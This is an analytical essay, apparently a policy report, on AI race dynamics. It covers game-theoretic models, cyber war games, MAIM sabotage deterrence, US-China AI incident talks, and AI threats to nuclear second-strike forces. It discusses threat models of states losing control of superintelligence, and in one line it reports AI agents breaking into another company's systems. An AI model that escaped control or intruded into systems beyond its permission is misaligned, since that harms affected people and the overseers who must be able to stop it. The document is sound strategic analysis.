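1. The leader gets its share of V if the AGI is safe, suffers D if it is not, and pays I either way. Its expected payoff is (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I.
2. The follower pays nothing and gets the smaller share, but it suffers the same catastrophe. Its expected payoff is SπV − (1−π)D.
3. Each state wants to go first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The term (1−π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and racing starts when V reaches I/((1−2S)π). This threshold does not contain D.
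4. Deploying is worth more than nothing only when V exceeds (I+(1−π)D)/((1−S)π), which does contain D.

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because within it both states rush to deploy something that each expects to make it worse off. If I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.5, the winner takes everything and the AGI has an even chance of being safe.

| D | Racing starts at V = | Deploying pays above V = | Width of the suicide region |
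|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 202 | 200 |

The region's width is the second threshold minus the first. Tan's proof reverses the subtraction, which gives the derivative the wrong sign, but the conclusion that the region widens as D grows is correct.

Suppose V is 50 and D is 100. A state that deploys expects 25 − 50 − 1, or a loss of 26. A state that lets its rival deploy expects a loss of 50, because it faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. On these assumptions, deploying is a terrible choice but still better than letting the rival deploy.

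In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about zero. The attacker then strikes only if V exceeds (I+(1−π)D)/π. With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 102 when D is 100 and 202 when D is 200, so greater damage makes a strike less attractive. A secure second-strike force raises the threshold much more by reducing π. If D is 100 and a first strike has only a 1 per cent chance of disarming the victim, V would have to exceed 10,000 to justify the strike.

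Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race when each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 0.5 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of ruin from 0.6 to 0.5. With D at 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the state, ten times the cost of deploying. The state would deploy first even if the AGI had no other value, and raising D would make it more eager to do so.

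### What happens if a state waits

When S is zero, the nuclear threshold in Tan's paper is the same expression as the threshold at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile. The two cases differ only in what Tan assumes about waiting. Waiting preserves the status quo in the nuclear case, but in the AGI case the other state deploys if one waits, so restraint does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

The threshold for racing depends on how likely the rival is to deploy if the state waits. In a small extension of the model, let *q* be that probability, and assume that otherwise nobody deploys. With S at zero, the state's expected loss from waiting is *q*(1−π)D, and racing starts when V reaches (I+(1−*q*)(1−π)D)/π.

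| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Racing starts, D = 100 | Racing starts, D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 22 |
| 50% | 52 | 102 |
| 0% | 102 | 202 |

D matters in every row except the top one. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12 when D is 100, and a worse catastrophe would raise it further. If waiting is certain to preserve the status quo, a shared catastrophe deters as strongly as nuclear retaliation does in Tan's comparison.

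The extension overstates the case for restraint in one respect. Tan describes losing the race as a loss of sovereignty, but the payoffs count it as zero. Suppose that being dominated by the winner also lowers a state's payoff by 100. With D at 100 and an even chance that the rival deploys, the fear of domination exactly offsets the fear of catastrophe, and racing starts at 2 again.

Tan accepts that waiting can be safe for a time. If reliable inspections confirmed that a rival was years from deploying AGI, a state could again consider whether deployment was worth the risk. Inspections would become dangerous later, because a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Tan's result is therefore most convincing for the last months of a close race and much less convincing for the years before.

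States probably should not treat a rival's decision whether to race as fixed, either. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find it implausible that an opponent is certain to race, and argue that one state's racing makes others more likely to race too. If they are right, a government that races because it assumes its rival will race may help cause the rival to do so.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is slight evidence against this, because the company gave up a planned release while its competitors carried on. But releasing a faulty model would have harmed OpenAI's own customers and reputation, and Tan agrees that harm falling only on the leader does deter. A government that feared losing its independence would have less reason to care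 about such harm.

Tan's two remedies are meant to create that kind of difference between leader and follower. A state could put up money that it would forfeit if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could agree to share the prize. With D at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the loser would need about 49.5 per cent of the prize for the race to start only when deployment was worthwhile for both states together. Sharing faces the commitment problem that Fearon identified, because a state strong enough to dominate its rival would also be strong enough to keep the whole prize.

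### A race that both sides could stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), a RAND report, reaches a more hopeful conclusion because both states in its model can hold back. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, the added risk lowers both payoffs by *c*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is *x*, which is less than one half.

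Restraint by both states is stable when (0.5−*x*)(A−B), the gain from accelerating alone before subtracting the shared cost, is less than that cost, *c*. If A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. With a shared cost of 10, a state that accelerates alone gets 74 instead of 60. Each state then does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had shown restraint. With a shared cost of 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual restraint.

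The larger cost does not guarantee restraint. If its rival is already accelerating, a state still gains 24 by joining in, because it suffers the shared cost either way. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium, in which neither state can do better by changing course alone. Tan's cancellation applies here only to a state that expects its rival to race.

How much trust restraint requires depends on the harm from the shared catastrophe, *c*. Accelerating gains a state 24 but brings on the catastrophe only if the rival would otherwise have held back. If *c* is 40, the state should accelerate when it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will accelerate. If *c* is 240, it should hold back unless it thinks that chance is above 90 per cent. A worse catastrophe can support restraint between rivals that trust each other only a little, but not between rivals that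 are each certain the other will accelerate.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the AI race a trust dilemma for a similar reason. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect that racing to build it will raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes using nuclear weapons as the same type of game, in which both sides prefer restraint as long as each can rely on the other to show it too. Building nuclear weapons is a different game, and the superpowers kept building them for decades.

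Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns good returns in the meantime. Each state can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. That threat works only if states can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI approaches because few rounds remain in which to punish a cheater. Tan's pessimism about the last stage of the race fits this model too.

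The strongest assumption in the RAND model is that both states agree about the size of the advantage and of the danger. If one government estimates the shared harm at 40 and the other at 10, the second will accelerate, and the first, knowing this, will do the same. Such disagreement is likely as long as no event like Hiroshima has shown what an uncontrolled AI would do.

Even where the risk of a shared AI catastrophe restrains both sides, it does not deter attack as a second-strike force does. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, so a state can avoid it by not attacking. An AI disaster could come from a mistake by either state, and the follower cannot choose to inflict one on the leader. The risk of disaster also does not protect a state from a rival whose AI turns out to be safe.

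### War games with a cyber advantage

The models assume rational governments, but there is some evidence about how people behave when they think a new technology has given them an advantage. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Most players were senior professionals, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

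The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way into the neighbour's nuclear command network. It was highly likely to work and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The vulnerability meant the neighbour could do the same to the team's own state. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

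| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about eight of the 97 teams did, judging by the percentages, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight had it would have been about 0.4 per cent. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is about five teams against three, which is too few to mean much.

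In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also knew their neighbour could do the same to them. This vulnerability did not deter the second group, and some of its members said it was a reason to act first. The exploit also encouraged other kinds of attack. Of the 43 teams that wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with air strikes, special forces or other means, and only four did not include it.

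Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a new capability is more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable to one. The teams that held the exploit are imperfect evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers had told them it would probably work. The teams without it are better evidence. In the second crisis, slightly more than 30 per cent of them included an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command network in their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested they could carry one out.

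Vulnerability alone mostly made players careful. Among those whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability restrained their use of nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would still work. But several vulnerable teams tried to protect themselves in ways that could start a war by accident, such as giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch or planning to automate the decision. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only their command network.

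An AI that was very good at breaking into networks would put a government in a similar position to the teams that had the exploit. The game probably exaggerates the temptation, because the researchers chose a worst case. They thought such an exploit was unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralised command network with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that such centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The players also made only one set of decisions in each crisis and never saw the neighbour respond, while a real president would have longer to think and far more to lose.

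Another set of games found that differences in AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategies. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on crisis simulations run in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. The simulations varied how much players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The two results are consistent if uncertainty about a rival's AI has little effect on players' choices, while holding a specific weapon expected to disarm the rival has a large one. The AI of early 2023 was also much weaker than today's, so the players may have seen little in it to fear or exploit.

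### When uncertainty makes leaders careful

According to an old argument, uncertainty prevents wars because a leader who cannot tell where a small war would end has a reason not to start one. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on this reasoning. He wrote in 1966 that a main consequence of limited war is "to raise the risk of larger war".

Schram (2025) models this risk in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* and finds that it makes the nuclear era more peaceful but can make the conflicts that do occur more aggressive. The risk accumulates because each month of fighting brings more false alarms, misread maps and attacks on command networks. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so their wars are the most likely to turn nuclear.

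In Schram's notation, *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α/(*p*(1−*p*)) is the rate at which the war ends conventionally. The chance of a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. For example, if *n* is 0.01 and α is 0.05 per month, a war between evenly matched sides lasts nearly five months on average and has a 4.8 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the average falls to less than two months and the chance of nuclear war to 1.8 per cent.

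States therefore have a reason to strike hard and finish quickly. Schram suggests this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. The same incentive also limits how much caution AI would produce. A leader who believes that AI has given him a 90 per cent chance of a quick victory will think he is likely to win and events are unlikely to get out of control. If he is wrong, he will discover only after starting the war that it is longer and riskier than he expected.

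Schelling's mechanism also requires that holding back reduces the danger. A leader can avoid most of the risk of escalation by staying out of a war over a border region. But if he is sure that a rival will release a dangerous AI anyway, he avoids very little by waiting, which is why Tan's states race. The risk of losing control of an AI could therefore make leaders careful about using it in a crisis without making them careful about building it.

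Uncertainty may do more to discourage preventive attacks. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy its rivals. If the adversary puts the chance of the first at 30 per cent, the second at 50 per cent given the first, and the third at 40 per cent given both, it sees a 6 per cent chance of being destroyed. That may well be too low to justify attacking a nuclear power. American promises of restraint need only keep that chance low until the adversary expects to catch up.

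Clearer evidence about AI could remove this protection. If the United States proved to the world that it was about to gain such an advantage, the first two doubts would disappear and the adversary's estimate would rise from 6 to 40 per cent. Clearly demonstrating the power of nuclear forces helps deter an attack because the victim could still retaliate, but demonstrating an AI that was about to make retaliation impossible would give the adversary a reason to attack while it still could.

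## Threatening to sabotage AI projects as a substitute for retaliation

A state that would rather attack a rival's AI project than let it succeed could say so in advance and hope that the rival never begins. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is based on this idea. Under MAIM, states discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, so AI does not have to work as a retaliatory force.

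### What MAIM forbids and what it threatens

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to impose its will on everyone else, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed. They therefore expect states to attack any project that seems likely to succeed.

MAIM forbids "destabilizing" AI projects but would allow ordinary commercial AI services. The main example of a destabilizing project is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their own successors. The paper describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would do a decade of AI development in a year.

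States would at first detect forbidden projects by spying. The paper claims that an undisclosed flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, is all a state needs to spy on most AI companies. Later, states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might do some of these inspections. They would read a site's code and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model, so no foreign official would see any secrets.

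If a state found a forbidden project, it could respond in steps.

1. It spies on the developer's communications, devices and buildings.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, by stealing the model weights, degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, or deletes code.
4. It attacks data centres or power plants physically.
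5. It widens the conflict by attacking many data centres or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper also proposes ways to keep the arrangement stable. AI powers would agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They would build the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, explain the steps of escalation to one another beforehand, and stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to reckless governments or terrorists. They might eventually install off-switches that several states would control jointly.

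### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which two states can each ruin the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two arrangements work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | Signs that an AI project is becoming dangerous |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
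| What the response does | Ruins the attacker | Delays or stops the project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What must survive | Retaliatory forces | The ability to sabotage |

Sabotage under MAIM is a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They object that critics such as Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation when they ask whether a state could retaliate reliably or tell who had attacked it. The objection is partly fair, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. But a government that blames the wrong country for a failed training run may retaliate against that country.

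Threatening to sabotage a dangerous AI project is in one way more believable than threatening nuclear retaliation, because a state that acts early enough to stop the project becomes safer, whereas a state that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying its enemy's. But acting early also makes the threat harder to believe, because the saboteur is usually still at peace and could lose that peace by acting, while the retaliating state is already in a nuclear war.

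The first four steps amount to deterrence by denial, since they threaten no loss greater than the prize. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue.

The objection is that sabotage without further punishment has to be almost certain to work when a successful project would be very valuable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, treats that value as enormous. Let *V* be the value of a successful project, *C* the cost of attempting it, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *P* any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *C* + *sP*. If *V* is 100, *C* is 10 and there is no further punishment, sabotage deters only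 if it works more than 90 per cent of the time. If *V* is 1,000, it has to work more than 99 per cent of the time. Adding a punishment of 9,000 lowers that requirement to about 10 per cent.

### Seven conditions

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a general checklist of seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

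1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Nuclear deterrence does well on the first three, because nobody can launch a nuclear attack without crossing an obvious line. MIRI thinks MAIM does worst on them.

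### Where to draw a red line

A state could approach an intelligence recursion without clearly starting one. Each new model does a little more of the research than the last, and no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over.

An earlier red line, such as a ban on models that could do AI research, would cover too many ordinary products, because a model that writes better software is also likely to be better at AI research. A red line at the recursion might leave rivals too little time to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have plenty of time, since in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. But those projections concern something without precedent, and a state would be risking a great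 deal by relying on them.

Monitoring would be hard as well, because a foreign government would have to judge from a distance what even developers struggle to measure. MIRI also argues that the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but it gets them only if the threat already works. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspect project, which MIRI likens to blackmail.

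Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with ordinary espionage and add inspections as the arrangement matures. Espionage could plausibly reveal companies' general plans, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly discussed using AI to speed up AI research. Spies can therefore learn that a company intends to automate its research more easily than they can learn how close it is to doing so.

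Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. If everything else fails, they argue, a rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

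The power-grid example works because the possible punishment is nuclear. A government that could lose its cities by crossing a vague line stays well away from it, but if the only penalty is a delayed training run, it has good reason to find out where the line is. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem for MAIM than for the nuclear threats that its defenders cite.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Other states could monitor these more easily, but everyone would have to give up or postpone some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines, so the two sides differ mainly over whether MAIM can begin without them.

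### The US–China incident channel

Talks between the United States and China in 2026 offer some evidence on whether rivals could communicate red lines. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next exchange was due by November.

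The announcements left the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be the contact on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

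Such a channel could help prevent an accidental war. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government that states a red line has to convey that it will attack deliberately if its rival builds a certain system.

Covert sabotage could also undermine the channel. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives a saboteur cover. If the victim used the channel to ask about a failed run, the saboteur would have to confess or lie. The same unpredictability makes covert sabotage a poor warning, because a rival that blames a faulty cooling system will not conclude that it has crossed a line.

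Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

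Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Their officials could still settle details in the separate formal dialogue, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported would resume on 27 November.

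The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and the September channel concerns accidents. Neither government named any AI development by the other that it would not tolerate. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. This is a poor start for MAIM, but it doesn't show that red lines are impossible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit missile defences until 1972.

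### How far sabotage could set a project back

Even a clear red line would achieve little if a rival expected to recover quickly from sabotage, and MIRI argues that recovery would usually be quick. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from a saved version. Destroying hardware is harder than interfering with training. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. MIRI says it likely affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

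Losing 11 per cent of its chips would not delay an AI project by much. If training speed depended only on the number of working chips, a run planned for 12 months would take about 13 and a half. The comparison may understate what a saboteur could do, since all the chips in a data centre depend on the same power and cooling. But an AI project can use chips of different types at sites belonging to different companies, and engineers who detected an attack could switch off the machines it had not yet reached.

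MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. The players often covertly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects then continue more slowly. MIRI's author had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but admitted that the sample was limited. Players can also agree to carry on after an imaginary missile strike much more easily than a company can carry on after a real one.

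Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile. The hardware costs billions of dollars and occupies sites that are hard to bury, most companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a state needs for the race. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could also hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for military work, which would reduce the owner's advantage without damaging any hardware.

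How much sabotage could set back an AI project depends partly on which stage the saboteur attacks. Training a frontier model takes a large, visible site. Running the AI researchers in an intelligence recursion might take less. The rough estimate for AI hackers in the Zero Energy test was about five chips per agent. At that rate, 10,000 AI researchers would need about 50,000 chips, less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest data centre in May 2026. Their experiments would need many more, so a saboteur could still slow the research by destroying the big sites. But a state that had already trained a good enough model could keep some of the research going elsewhere.

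Export controls can delay a rival without sabotage. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reported that Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead, so such pressure seems much easier to apply than a missile strike. But China can't slow American projects in the same way unless it can cut off something they need just as badly.

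### Whether a state would dare

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China attacked an American AI project to avoid being dominated, it would risk nuclear war, and its leaders might prefer to risk domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of the power grid supports this objection. If fear of American nuclear weapons keeps rivals from attacking the grid, it may also keep them from attacking a power plant that supplies a data centre.

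Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them. This is convincing for espionage and covert sabotage, which states already practise, but much less so for missile strikes on another nuclear power. A rival would therefore find threats of covert sabotage easier to believe, but covert sabotage would also delay its project less.

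MIRI acknowledges that a state could prove its determination by escalating one step at a time. But each step would give the target time to move equipment, strengthen its defences and threaten retaliation. Early sabotage could also make the target more determined and secretive, as Waltz expected of Arab governments after the Israeli strike on Iraq.

Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed red lines.

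### Whether the prize is worth the risk

According to MIRI, a government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, and that losing the race could mean its destruction, would probably keep trying to build it even if sabotage might delay it. MIRI is less sure whether governments would respond to costs and benefits at all. Cautious leaders might hold back for fear of losing a huge investment, even if the odds favoured trying. Others might gamble because they expected disaster if they waited, or might let private companies press ahead because they were afraid to interfere with the country's best chance of winning.

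*Superintelligence Strategy* itself contains some of the best evidence for MIRI's view. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative was falling behind. A government willing to take that risk would probably accept a high risk of sabotage too.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China stays about six months behind and AI improves gradually, neither country may ever get a lead large enough to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. MAIM therefore requires a recursion to be fast enough to frighten a rival into acting but slow enough to give it time to act.

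Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even if a rival raced regardless. Protecting its projects would leave the rival with less money for research. If states threatened recursions more severely than other methods, the rival might choose a safer method. They add that if the rival fortified its data centres and refused all inspections, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. The first two benefits are real but modest, since they only slow or redirect a race that deterrence has failed to prevent. Other states could misread the fortification, because a government that only feared an attack would also fortify its data centres.

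### The odds of a delay

Delaney estimates that MAIM would have about a 25 per cent chance of working if the United States led in AI and China threatened sabotage. He multiplies three probabilities to get this figure. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

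These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney is also Wildeford's co-author, so his analysis is not an independent check on theirs. The product would fall to 15 per cent if each estimate were ten points lower and rise to 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. The first two estimates alone give a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States then backed down.

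Sabotage guarantees neither punishment nor delay. To threaten severe punishment, a state must threaten things other than AI projects, and that threat rests on its conventional or nuclear forces. A capable and determined state would probably cause some delay. A six-month delay would roughly cancel the recent American lead, which would matter a great deal to China. Hendrycks and Khoja propose relying on MAIM only for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable, so it has to meet a lower standard than nuclear deterrence.

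Even that standard is demanding if a saboteur has to keep causing short delays. Suppose each attack has a 60 per cent chance of setting a project back by six months. Delaying it by two years would take four successful attacks in a row, and the chance of that is about 13 per cent, or lower if the defenders learn from each attack. A larger attack could cause a longer delay at once. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough of the electricity grid and enough electronics to set American AI back by years, but a state that did this would be starting the kind of war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

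## What AI does to existing nuclear second-strike forces

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, already have nuclear weapons, so neither needs AI to threaten ruinous retaliation. The loser of an AI race can still deter an attack on its own territory if its nuclear weapons stay secure, but it may have no deterrent left if AI allows the winner to destroy or block them.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they point to North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength but can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. This is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems, because North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery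 long before it had a bomb. But it does suggest that an AI-driven economic boom would not by itself let one nuclear power dictate to another.

To do that, the stronger state would have to defeat the weaker one's second strike. It could destroy the weapons before they are fired, cut the communications that leaders use to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably try all three, since a good missile defence could shoot down the few weapons that the first attack missed.

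### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and it gets distorted on the way. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect a steel hull's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and underwater drones have weak batteries and poor communications. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years.

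Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges and netting or in tunnels. AI is better suited to this search because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and because China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model to recognise them.

Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker that finds a truck must still send its location to a weapon, which must arrive before the truck has moved. After 20 minutes, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 310 square kilometres. The attacker can therefore cut the area to a quarter by halving the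 delay, and the defender can quadruple it by doubling its trucks' speed.

### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system. An intruder might only need to delay retaliation while other forces hunted for submarines and launchers.

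The intruder could not rehearse on the real network, though, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the intruder's knowledge of the network's closely guarded design. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was imminent. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation, because some nuclear states have planned for their forces losing contact with national leaders. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters of instruction for this case, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for it.

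Missile defence has to stop perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, usually in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt its training data. A state that expected its missiles to fail could also deliver warheads in other ways, such as with Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

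### An attack that has to work everywhere

Each of these tasks would be difficult alone, and a disarming first strike requires success against every target at nearly the same time. Suppose a rival has five submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the roads, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 105 | Average number that survive |
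|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 99% | 35% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

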